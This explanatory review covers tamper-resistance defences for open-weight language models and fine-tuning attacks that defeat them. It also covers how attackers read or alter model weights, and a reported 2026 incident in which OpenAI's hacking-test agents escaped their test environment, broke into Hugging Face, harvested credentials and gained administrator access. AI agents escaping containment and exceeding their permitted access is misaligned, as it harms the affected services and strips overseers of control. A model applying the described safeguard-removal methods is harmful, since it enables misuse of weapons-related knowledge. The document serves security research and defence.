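Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. They measured its knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons but leave out the dangerous details. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

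They ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biosecurity model and 24 on each of the other models, usually for 500 steps. The table gives the results from the revised version of their paper.

| Subject | WMDP score without TAR | With TAR, before attack | With TAR, average after attack | General knowledge without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
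| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

A model treated with RMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge, also had a low biosecurity score of 31.2% before the attacks, but its score averaged 64.9% after them. TAR was clearly better on these tests, although it lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 11 percentage points.

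The averages hide some failures, which matter because a real attacker would choose an attack that works. If 24 attacks left the score at 30% and two restored it to 70%, the average would be only 33%. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less reliable against fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added parameters. Qi and colleagues point out that only two of the 28 attacks in the original evaluation were of this kind, so they had little effect on the average.

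TAR's robustness also depended on which attacks its developers simulated in training. One kind of attack broke an early version, restoring its biosecurity score to an average of 58.7%. When Tamirisa and colleagues added a short form of that attack to training, the score after the attack fell to 29.7%. They could fix a weakness they knew about, but this result doesn't show how well TAR would resist attacks they hadn't considered.

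TAR did less to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning, jailbreak prompts succeeded against the TAR model 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training.

### Representation noising

*Representation Noising* (2024) introduced RepNoise, a defence that trains the model without simulating an attacker. The training aims to make the model worse at predicting harmful text, preserve its performance on harmless text, and make its internal representations of harmful text look like random noise. The last aim applies to every layer, because a safeguard in only a few layers might leave useful information in the others.

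RepNoise's inventors first tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model with 7 billion parameters. Qi and colleagues report that in that evaluation, the defended model refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The inventors noted that some more aggressive training settings could defeat the defence.

Tamirisa and colleagues found that jailbreaks succeeded 74.5% of the time against a RepNoise model after fine-tuning. RepNoise did no better than ordinary refusal training on Llama-3, where the rate was 72.5%, though the comparison is rough because the base models differ.

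### The 2024 re-evaluation

Qi and colleagues re-tested the published TAR and RepNoise models, mostly with the kinds of attack the models were claimed to resist. Small changes to these attacks reversed many of the original results.

The simplest change was to repeat an attack with the training examples in a different random order. RepNoise's original code never shuffled the examples, so every run of an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, reshuffling the examples each time. At two of the three learning rates tested, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack.

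TAR gave similar results. In its original evaluation, two attacks failed completely and a third raised the biosecurity score to about 45%. Over five runs of each attack, the best score was above 60% for all three, close to the original model's score. An attacker needs only one success and can keep trying. If an attack works in one run out of five, the chance of at least one success is 67% after five runs and 99% after twenty.

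Tamirisa and colleagues traced part of the problem to a software fault. A default setting had overridden their random seeds, so the attacks in their evaluation presented the data only in orders already used in TAR's training. After correcting this, they found that TAR's resistance was consistent for 500 steps but varied at 1,000, the length of Qi and colleagues' attacks. They had originally claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps, but in the revised paper they claim only hundreds. The re-evaluation therefore refutes the original claim but is weaker evidence against the narrower one.

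Qi and colleagues also examined why some attacks on TAR failed. In the first few training steps, the gradients became so large that the attacker's updates probably damaged the model. Slightly different training settings avoided this, and the attack then consistently restored most of the biosecurity score.

They also questioned whether either defence had removed any knowledge. If a model has lost information, fine-tuning on unrelated text shouldn't bring it back. Yet fine-tuning the RepNoise model on only 100 harmless examples largely restored its willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning TAR on text that it was supposed to remember also restored most of its score on the biosecurity questions. Tamirisa and colleagues had seen almost no recovery after fine-tuning on economics texts, so the outcome depends on the data and settings. But a single recovery is enough to show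 that the knowledge was still there.

An attacker could get around the safeguard in the first published TAR model without changing its weights. Wrapping the same questions in the model's usual chat format raised its score from about 25% to more than 45%. Tamirisa and colleagues found that biology text had contaminated the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities. A corrected model no longer had this weakness, but it often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" and scored 4.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model. Such a model's poor performance on weapons questions may be partly due to a general loss of ability.

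### The comparison with distillation

Like defensive distillation, TAR and RepNoise were first tested against a limited set of attacks, and small changes to those attacks reversed the results. Both TAR and distillation also left a weakness in place but made it harder for the attack to find. Distillation made the attacker's gradients vanish, while TAR made them too large in the first steps.

The comparison is limited because Tamirisa and colleagues tested many more attacks than the inventors of distillation did and trained their model against simulated attackers. A tamper-resistant safeguard is also meant to make attacks take more work, whereas a defence against adversarial examples doesn't make the model more robust if it only slows the search for them. If TAR reliably forced attackers to use many more steps, it would achieve part of its purpose even if they eventually succeeded.

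### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A developer can instead keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens of text. The final stage of training, which covered the last 50 billion tokens, used more scientific and instructional material.

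The filter uses a list of 6,178 technical terms related to biological threats. The strong version removes every document that contains at least two of them, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training stage and 9% in the final one. A weaker version does the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it passes these documents to a classifier and keeps those it classifies as harmless. Filtering increased the computation needed for training by less than 1%.

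O'Brien and colleagues also corrected a weakness in the WMDP biosecurity test. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, so a model can do well without any knowledge of biology. They dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second test, they don't show the model the options together, and they check which answer the model assigns the highest probability. The table shows the scores before any attack.

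| Training data | Multiple choice | Options not shown | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |
| Weaker filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |

When the options were hidden, both filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Their general knowledge scores fell by less than two percentage points, much less than under TAR.

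The attackers then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subjects. This text included papers used to write the test questions, which should have helped the attackers. In ten earlier studies of such attacks, each study's longest run had lasted between 8 and 3,000 steps.

O'Brien and colleagues present the scores after fine-tuning as graphs, without exact figures. They report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. For those safeguards, they tested two forms of circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. They left out TAR because it required a lot of computation and had done poorly in earlier tests.

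Filtering also passed the check that TAR and RepNoise had failed. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' biosecurity scores, but the same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge rather than failing to show it.

The budget of 10,000 steps is still small in absolute terms. The attack used about 0.06% as much text as the original training and took 17 hours on two processors. A forum essay, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the attack cost about $200, and its author knows of no rigorous study of how such safeguards scale to larger models. O'Brien and colleagues agree that an attacker who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands, but they think good training data may be harder to get, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.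 A limit on data may therefore reflect an attacker's real costs better than a limit on steps, although an attacker who can copy an existing dataset avoids much of that expense.

The models in this study were also weak for their size. Even the unfiltered model scored only 43% on the biosecurity questions, so filtering had little knowledge to remove. The results may not apply to more capable models.

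Filtering also does not stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer with each question, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied such passages. People who can already find the right passage may gain less from the model, though it could still help them understand or apply the information.

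Filtering also appears to work for specialised facts but not for general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained with toxic and harmful text filtered out, and found that they were not consistently more resistant to fine-tuning. They suggest that a model needs precise knowledge to answer a technical question, but not to produce insults or agree to a harmful request.

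### Tampering as a test of other safeguards

Developers can also use fine-tuning attacks to test models whose weights they don't plan to publish. A tester with write access can change a model's weights or activations directly, whereas a prompt can influence the activations only indirectly. If these stronger attacks fail to bring out a harmful capability, prompts probably won't either.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) tested this idea on models with several kinds of safeguard. The success of some tampering attacks correlated with the success of prompt-based attacks that the researchers had held back for comparison. A few underlying factors also accounted for much of the variation in how well models resisted different attacks. A few tampering tests might therefore help predict how a model will respond to new prompts.

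Tampering attacks give an estimate of what prompts can do, not a guaranteed upper limit, because a tampering attack can fail if it is poorly chosen or tuned. The first TAR model did well in an evaluation based on fine-tuning, but changing the format of the questions revealed knowledge that the evaluation had missed. Testers who want to use tampering as a bound need to try several attacks and tune each one properly.

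Such tests matter most for open-weight models, since anyone can tamper with them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) used extensive fine-tuning attacks, but O'Brien and colleagues note that it doesn't report how many examples or steps the attacks involved. That makes it hard to compare its attackers with those in other studies. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), public documents don't suggest that leading developers of open-weight models rigorously test what their models can do with the safeguards removed.

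### Results from 2026

Researchers have proposed dozens of defences against tampering, but newer work, such as *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), continues to find weaknesses. Other researchers have focused on making tests of these defences more comparable. *TamperBench* (2026) collects attacks and defences in one toolkit and measures both harmfulness and general ability after each attack, so a safeguard can't score well simply by ruining the model.

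*TamperTest*, another testing framework, measures safety and ability throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after. These measurements can show when a safeguard fails, which matters for a defence such as TAR that may hold for 500 steps and fail by 1,000. *TamperTest* also combines the measurements into a single score, which makes models easier to compare, but two models with the same score could fail at different points.

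*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that even a good fine-tuning test is an incomplete test of a safeguard. People who run a model on their own computers can also change its prompts or its internal activations while it is running, which takes far fewer resources than training and leaves the weights unchanged. A safeguard could therefore withstand all the fine-tuning in the test and still fail against one of these attacks.

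## How attackers come to read or change real models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can read and retrain their own copy. Reading a company's private model is harder because the attacker must first get its weights, and changing what other people receive requires altering the copy they use. The public record shows several common ways to read a real model, but far fewer cases in which someone changed a model that others relied on. Some attackers have had access that might have let them do so.

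### What practitioners report

The most detailed figures come from an April to July 2023 survey of 271 people working with AI in industry, reported in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023). In an anonymous questionnaire of 43 questions, respondents chose one AI project and said whether third parties could access its training data, model, inputs and outputs. About half of them had models in production, and most worked for companies in Europe or North America.

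| What a third party could do | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| See the model's outputs | 49.1% |
| Send inputs to the model | 39.5% |
| Access the model itself | 7.7% |
| Access the model and send it inputs | 4.1% |
| Access the training data | 6.6% |
| Access the training data and send inputs | 4.7% |

An outsider with read access who wants to use adversarial examples needs the combination in the fourth row, which 4.1% of respondents, or about 11 people, reported. The conditions for an attack without access to the model were about eight times as common, at 34.6%. These shares are slightly too low because they include people who skipped a question in the total. The paper also gives a second figure for access to the weights, 4.8%, but the question it cites is about test data in the printed questionnaire. By either figure, few respondents let outsiders read their models.

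Grosse and colleagues compared the answers with the assumptions behind six kinds of attack: poisoning, backdoors, adversarial examples, model stealing and two attacks on the privacy of training data. They found that all six were possible in at least some of the projects, but also concluded that research is "often too generous with the attacker".

For example, 36.5% of respondents allowed third parties no queries over the whole time a model was available, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% set a limit between 100 and 1,000, the range that eight of the eleven query-based attacks in the comparison needed. The label-based attack described earlier takes about 5,500 queries per image, and at most 24% of respondents would have allowed that many. Grosse and colleagues add that query limits are a poor basis for judging whether a model is secure, because a company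 can easily change them.

An attacker could also influence a model without access to the company's systems, by altering public sources of its training data. In the survey, about 17% of respondents whose training data was closed to outsiders took more than half of it from public sources. Respondents also relied heavily on other people's work; 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models, and 88.8% used open-source code.

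The survey provides much less information about insiders. Grosse and colleagues report only what third parties could access, so the 75.5% of respondents who described their model as inaccessible may still have had many coworkers who could read it. They also didn't ask who could change the weights. They warn that respondents could describe only the channels they knew about, and that the real threat may be greater.

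In a more recent study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals and tested two training exercises on 15 students. Five of the professionals had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. Of the eight who had worked with neural networks, five thought poisoned training data best described the likely attack, two chose altered inputs, and one chose reverse-engineering the model. The sample is too small to estimate how often any attack occurs, and the study doesn't measure who has access to models.

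### Attacks reported outside the laboratory

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) looked for attacks that had happened in practice. They began with the case studies in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and added some well-known papers that claimed to describe practical attacks. Eight cases remained after they removed those that had too little documentation or involved only human effort. Many of the eight were demonstrations by researchers, with no evidence that anyone had used the attack to cause harm.

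Attacks that rely on complete knowledge of a model have been rated as generally impractical, because someone with that much access usually has an easier way to do damage. For example, an intruder who can alter a hospital's scans without being noticed could change the patient's record instead. Malware authors can often avoid detection with ordinary tools that disguise a file's contents.

Raff and colleagues judged the likelihood of a white-box attack to be about zero in their risk table, and did not measure it. Their rating applies to an attacker who needs more than read access to the model. They define a white-box attacker as someone who knows everything about the model and its defences and also has a copy of the training data. Carlini and Wagner's attacks on distillation needed only the weights and some images to alter.

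Their review identifies two situations in which a robust model helps most. One is after a security breach, when a thief may have the information needed for a white-box attack. The other is when a company has to give the model to its users, some of whom may take the product apart. In both situations, the attacker can read the model but doesn't change it.

The antivirus product Cylance is an example of the second situation. It combined a machine-learning detector with a list of features found in harmless programs, meant to prevent false alarms. Researchers reverse-engineered the list from the product and added strings from it to malicious files, which Cylance then classified as harmless. They could read part of the system and changed only their own files. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies, because antivirus companies sell to home users and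 can't choose who examines the product.

In one example of the first situation, a facial recognition company left its code and training data open to anyone through a misconfigured web server. Raff and colleagues treat this as an ordinary security failure that could have enabled white-box attacks, but they do not report that anyone carried one out.

They also estimate when a robust model is worth its loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models have equal expected costs when

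z = A · p

If accuracy is 95% and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model is worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers lose roughly six points, which would be worthwhile only if more than 6% of inputs were attacks.

The result changes greatly if a successful attack costs more than an ordinary mistake. If cₐ is the cost of a successful attack and cₙ the cost of an ordinary error, the condition becomes

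cₙ · (1 − p) · z = cₐ · p · (A − z)

If an attack costs 100 times as much, the same six-point loss is worthwhile when about one input in 1,500 is an attack. The calculation leaves out the computation needed to train a robust model, which Raff and colleagues put at 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual amount. It also requires an estimate of p, which few companies have. Raff and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of the model's predictions by hand, which would at least put an upper limit on how common attacks could be.

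### Ways to read a private model

An attacker may be able to read most of a model without breaking into anything. Nearly half of the respondents to Grosse and colleagues' survey fine-tuned third-party models, and many such models are public. The attacker can download the same starting model, make adversarial examples on it and hope that they also fool the fine-tuned version. Raff and colleagues note that vision systems often start from well-known networks, which makes some of their details easy to guess. But a guess is much less useful than the real weights. In realistic tests that Raff and colleagues cite, attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge.

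Models that run on phones are easier to obtain, because the weights have to be on the device. In 2021, Sun and colleagues examined 46,753 popular apps from American and Chinese app stores. They found that 41% of the apps that used machine learning did not protect their models at all, so anyone could copy the model out of the installation file. They also extracted models from 66% of the apps that used encryption or other protection by watching the apps run, since the phone has to decrypt the weights before using them. Extraction lets an outsider read the whole model, but not change the copies on other people's phones.

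Weights can also leak from people who received them legitimately. In February 2023, Meta released its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights. The leak required no intrusion, because each approved researcher already had a complete copy. People who downloaded the weights could read and alter their own copies, but Meta's original files did not change.

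Raff and colleagues doubt that stealing a model makes sense, because a thief could build one instead, and a thief who relied on stealing would always be behind the original developer. They point out that open-source developers reproduced much of the ability of an early OpenAI model within a year. This argument is weaker for models that only a few companies can afford to train. It also doesn't cover a thief who wants the weights in order to attack the model or remove its safeguards, rather than to compete with its developer.

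Employees have stolen AI secrets too. In the best-known prosecution, a US jury convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. His job gave him legitimate access to confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, and he copied them to a personal account without permission. The case shows that an insider can remove valuable files from a large AI company over many months, but it did not concern model weights and is not evidence that he could have read or changed a model.

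### Malicious uploads and compromised packages

Attackers can reach many users at once through public model repositories. CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (2026) describes a repository on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, that imitated a privacy tool released by OpenAI. Its description was almost identical to the original's. Its script for starting the model downloaded and ran a program that stole passwords and other credentials from Windows computers. The repository recorded 244,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it.

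The number of downloads doesn't show how many computers were infected, because a download alone doesn't run the script and the program worked only on Windows. The attacker controlled only the imitation and had no access to OpenAI's model. The reported attack was in the loading script, with no mention of altered weights. This is ordinary malware, which requires much less skill than the handcrafted backdoors and stealth neurons described earlier.

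Such an attack can still lead to read or write access to other models. Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* points out that AI developers often keep access tokens on their computers, which can open private model repositories. A stolen token that only permits downloads gives read access, while one that permits uploads may let the thief replace a model under its owner's name. Checking the file against a published hash would not reveal the replacement if the thief could change the hash too.

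Attackers have used software packages in the same way. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the main public index of Python software. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, depended on a package with the same name that was stored elsewhere. For several days, people who installed PyTorch's daily test version on Linux got the malicious package instead. It collected files and login keys from their computers. Because the attacker could run code on machines that developers used to build models, they may have been able to read or alter those models. In its account of the incident, PyTorch described stolen data but did not mention changed weights.

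Grosse and colleagues cite research showing that a compromised library could also change a model's initial weights or the order of its training data. Either change could affect the finished model even if the owner checked every training example. Grosse and colleagues call these attacks complex because the attacker first has to get the library onto the developer's machine. The torchtriton case shows that this step is realistic.

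An attacker can interfere with many other parts of a production system. Bitton and colleagues list 15 components of a typical one, including the training data store, the labeling software, the training process, the repository of finished models and the server that runs them. In a research project, someone often does this work by hand on a single computer. A production system may do it automatically on many machines and retrain the model whenever new data arrives. An attacker who can write to the model repository can replace the weights directly, while one who can alter the labels may have to wait for the next training run. Frequent retraining also makes tampering harder to notice, because the weights change regularly for legitimate reasons and each new version needs a new trusted hash.

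### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

The most thoroughly documented intrusion into a site that hosts models took place in July 2026. The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. They escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for material that would help them solve the test. Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source four days later.

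The intrusion began with a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's servers automatically process uploaded datasets to display their contents, and the agents used flaws in the processing software to run commands on the servers. They then used credentials they had collected to reach other parts of the system. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives the same figures.

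None of these accounts reports that the agents exposed or altered a hosted model file. Hugging Face wrote that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models and that it had checked its published software packages. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) includes a statement that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to the tests they were trying to solve. OpenAI's chapter on the intrusion describes stolen datasets, credentials and code, but no stolen model files.

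The agents did have some write access. They changed a private code repository at Hugging Face and proposed adding the change to the main code, but the request was closed before anything reached users. Earlier, one agent had found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, and shared the credentials with other agents. OpenAI doesn't say which repositories these accounts could change. If any contained a model, the agents might have been able to replace its weights without breaking into Hugging Face.

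The evidence supports the conclusion that the agents did not alter public models, but it is weaker on what they could have done. Hugging Face published its statement within days of the attack, while it was still checking whether customer data had been affected, and the statement referred only to tampering with public models. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that finding no unauthorised package does not prove that the agents lacked the access to create one. Finding no large data transfer in the available logs also does not prove that the agents took no data.

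The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems, where they started with access similar to an insider's. OpenAI had given them a shared credential for an internal server that supplied software packages, and in June they exploited a flaw in that server to gain administrator access. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new tests in early July. On 19 July, other agents used a signing key left over from the earlier attacks to forge a new administrator credential, then gained administrator access to a cluster of machines. Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets. In a separate attack, they placed their own software in an internal cache under the name of a trusted package. Any machine that requested the package could then have received the agents' software instead, though OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. The same method could in principle replace a model file if the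 system fetched models from such a cache without checking them.

OpenAI's account of this activity doesn't mention stolen or altered weights. To protect the weights of the research model behind most of the attack, OpenAI says it stopped using the model, moved its saved versions to restricted storage, removed the copies researchers had been using and began changing the encryption keys. It also plans tighter network and access controls, more monitoring and regular automated security tests. OpenAI designed these measures to contain AI agents, but fewer copies and narrower permissions would also limit what a human employee could read or change.

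### Insiders who change a model or its instructions

Public cases of insiders deliberately tampering with models are rare. In October 2024, the Chinese technology company ByteDance said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. The intern therefore had write access to a training process. ByteDance said that the interference did not affect its commercial models and that reports of the damage were exaggerated. The intern appears to have wanted to sabotage colleagues' work, and nothing in the company's statement suggests a backdoor in a finished model.

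In May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by the American company xAI, began bringing up claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had bypassed the usual review and made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives with each user's message. The company did not name the person, but the change presumably required internal access. It altered the behaviour of a widely used model without changing its weights.

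A hash of the weight file would not have revealed the change to Grok, because the change was to its instructions and left the file the same. A hash would not have helped ByteDance either, because weights are supposed to change during training. Both companies needed to control who could alter the instructions or the training process, and to record each alteration.

The Grok case also shows that an insider may not need to edit weights. Changing a few sentences of instructions takes no knowledge of neural networks and affects every user at once, but the change is easy to discover and reverse. A backdoor in the weights is harder to create but could remain unnoticed for much longer, so an insider who wants a lasting effect has more reason to choose it.

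### Security levels for model weights

Security that stops an opportunistic thief may not stop an intelligence service. In 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels for the weights of advanced models, based on the attackers each level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the protection should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional individuals or small groups looking for easy targets |
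| 3 | Criminal organisations and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their ordinary operations |
| 5 | The most capable of these organisations when the theft is a top priority |

Each level includes the protections of the levels below it. RAND also listed 38 ways to attack a developer, such as exploiting a software flaw, bribing an employee or getting physical access to a machine. An attacker needs only one that works, and a defense against one may not stop another. For example, encrypting the stored weights does not stop an employee whose account can decrypt them.

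Level 3 is the first to cover insiders, so a company could reach level 2 and still have no reliable protection against its own staff. Even level 3 covers only some insiders. An employee who works for a foreign intelligence service may have the service's tools and advice, and so belongs with the attackers at levels 4 and 5.

The levels measure protection against theft, which lets an attacker read the weights. Some of the same precautions also help against tampering, especially limits on how many people can reach the weights. But a filter that prevents large files from leaving the network would stop someone from copying a model of several hundred gigabytes, but would not stop an insider from editing a few weights, since the edit sends nothing out. A model can be well protected against theft and still be open to changes by anyone who controls its training.

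### Attacks that stay out of the record

A successful evasion usually leaves little trace. If a malware file passes a detector, the detector logs it as harmless, and the detector's owner may never learn of the mistake. Cases often become public because researchers announced their own success, as with Cylance, or because the attack had obvious effects, as with Grok. The public would learn of an insider who copied the weights or planted a backdoor only if the company found out and chose to disclose it. Companies have reasons to stay silent, including embarrassment, legal risk and the fear of giving others the idea.

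The surveys cannot fill this gap. Grosse and colleagues asked respondents to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they would be to notice an attack on their AI systems. The answers clustered around the middle, which suggested people were guessing, and Grosse and colleagues left them out of the analysis.

Even conspicuous attacks can be difficult to recognise. Hugging Face's analysis used a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI received an alert about unusual network activity and traced it to the same hacking test. Staff on duty advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken over an internal server, and they removed the intruders' access. But OpenAI resumed the tests two days later and did not link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July. An employee who makes one small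 change with a valid account produces far fewer signals than these intruders did.

The public record is probably biased in both directions. Undetected attacks and privately settled thefts make strong access look rarer than it is. But security companies benefit from publicising malicious uploads, and download counts can make these look more damaging than they were. The few confirmed cases of altered weights are therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare. They are better evidence that attackers seeking money or passwords have had easier methods, since the uploads and packages investigators examined contained ordinary malware.

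## Whether defences should be judged against strong access

Most tests of defences assume an attacker who can read the whole model, but few companies in Grosse and colleagues' survey gave outsiders that access. Researchers disagree about whether such tests are too demanding. The answer depends on the type of access, because the main arguments for testing against an attacker who can read the model don't apply to one who can change it.

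### Kerckhoffs's principle

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Kerckhoffs proposed six rules for military ciphers. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third was that its users must be able to change the key at will. In *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, Petitcolas gives the modern version, that security must lie only in the choice of keys and everything else should be treated as public.

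The principle is based on how hard it is to recover from a leak. An army can't hide a widely used cipher for long, because the enemy captures equipment and bribes staff. Changing a key is much easier than replacing the whole system. A company whose defence works only while nobody knows about it has the same problem, because it needs a new defence after every leak.

Some researchers have tested their defences against attackers who don't know the defence exists. Athalye and Carlini (2018) reply in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* that even a black-box attacker may know which defence is in use and lack only its exact parameters. Athalye and colleagues would assume that every attacker at least knows the architecture and the training algorithm and can send queries.

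Neither of these minimums includes the weights. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore supports testing against attackers who know the defence, but it supports giving them full read access only if the weights can't serve as the key. It doesn't support giving them write access, because an enemy who captures a cipher machine learns how it works but can't rewire the machines still in use.

### What a key would be in a classifier

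Carlini and colleagues say a secret must be easy to replace and impossible to work out from queries. Random numbers drawn anew for each input can meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to the model's output fails the second, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the one they received.

The weights themselves could be treated as a key. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a "translucent-box" attacker, who knows the training process but not the weights, and argues that this fits Kerckhoffs's principle. It recommends testing against this attacker as well as one with full read access. But weights make a poor key. Changing them requires another training run, and although changing a cryptographic key makes the old one useless, many old adversarial examples may still work on the retrained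 network because they transfer between similar networks.

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, add a separate secret key. Their system uses the key to shuffle the pixels of each image before classifying it. Every device has its own key, so two self-driving cars would shuffle pixels differently. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which allows 784!, or about 10¹⁹³⁰, possible orders.

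There are too many possible orders to try them all, but an attacker who can query the model doesn't need to know the order. They can treat the shuffling and the network as a single classifier, then train a substitute on its outputs or trace its decision boundary. The key mainly protects against someone who has the network's weights but not the key.

Taran and colleagues also concede that an attacker who sees the shuffled images can easily discover the key. Two images are enough, because with 256 grey levels a pixel can have 65,536 different pairs of values across them. The attacker can give each of the 784 pixels its own pair and see where each pair ends up. The defence therefore depends on keeping the inside of the running system hidden.

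Later key-based defences have similar problems. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) shuffles the pixels within each block in the same order. A 16-pixel block would have about 2 × 10¹³ possible orders, equivalent to a 44-bit key, whereas modern ciphers normally use at least 128 bits. The paper tests an attacker who guesses keys at random, which is easier to withstand than one who learns from the model's outputs. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), the provider transforms the training images with the key, so changing the key means retraining the model. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) acknowledges that carefully designed adaptive attacks can bypass an earlier key-based defence, and proposes using several secrets instead.

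Taran and colleagues doubt that defences against white-box attacks will often be practical, because they believe every secure algorithm contains some secret. Encryption needs a secret so that only the holder of the key can read a message. A classifier should give everyone the right label, so it has no such need. Randomized smoothing, for example, guarantees that the label stays the same within a small radius of the input, without keeping anything secret.

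### The worst-case argument

An attacker with read access can also send queries. Let 𝒬 be the set of attacks available to someone who can only send queries, and ℛ the larger set available to someone who can also read the model. If E(a) is the error rate that attack a causes, then for the same model, goal and budget

max over a in 𝒬 of E(a) ≤ max over a in ℛ of E(a)

A defence that survives every attack in ℛ therefore survives every attack in 𝒬, but the reverse doesn't follow. This is a strong practical reason to test with read access, because the developer then doesn't have to predict how much a future attacker will know. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* adds that read access allows the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement of robustness. It also says that such tests became common partly because researchers published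 their models.

However, the inequality applies to the best possible attacks, and a tester runs only a few. A defence such as distillation can therefore seem to do better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues call this "hardness inversion" in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). A test with read access covers attackers without it only if the test also includes the attacks they would use.

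The attackers' goal and budget must also be the same. Gilmer and colleagues tested an adversarially trained MNIST network that had withstood many attacks limited to changes of 0.3 in L∞ distance. They drew a line across each digit at a random angle, without using the weights or training data, and needed a median of six queries to cause an error. The lines exceeded the permitted distance, so this doesn't refute the defence's claim, but it means that an outsider free to make larger changes could succeed where an attacker with full read access had failed.

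The worst-case argument also sets no limit on how much access to assume. An attacker with write access can do more than one who can only read the model, so the same reasoning would favour testing every defence against someone who can overwrite all the weights. Every defence would fail that test, so it couldn't distinguish good defences from bad ones. Gilmer and colleagues recommend threat models in which neither the attacker nor the defender always wins. Full write access doesn't meet that standard, but write access to a limited number of weights might.

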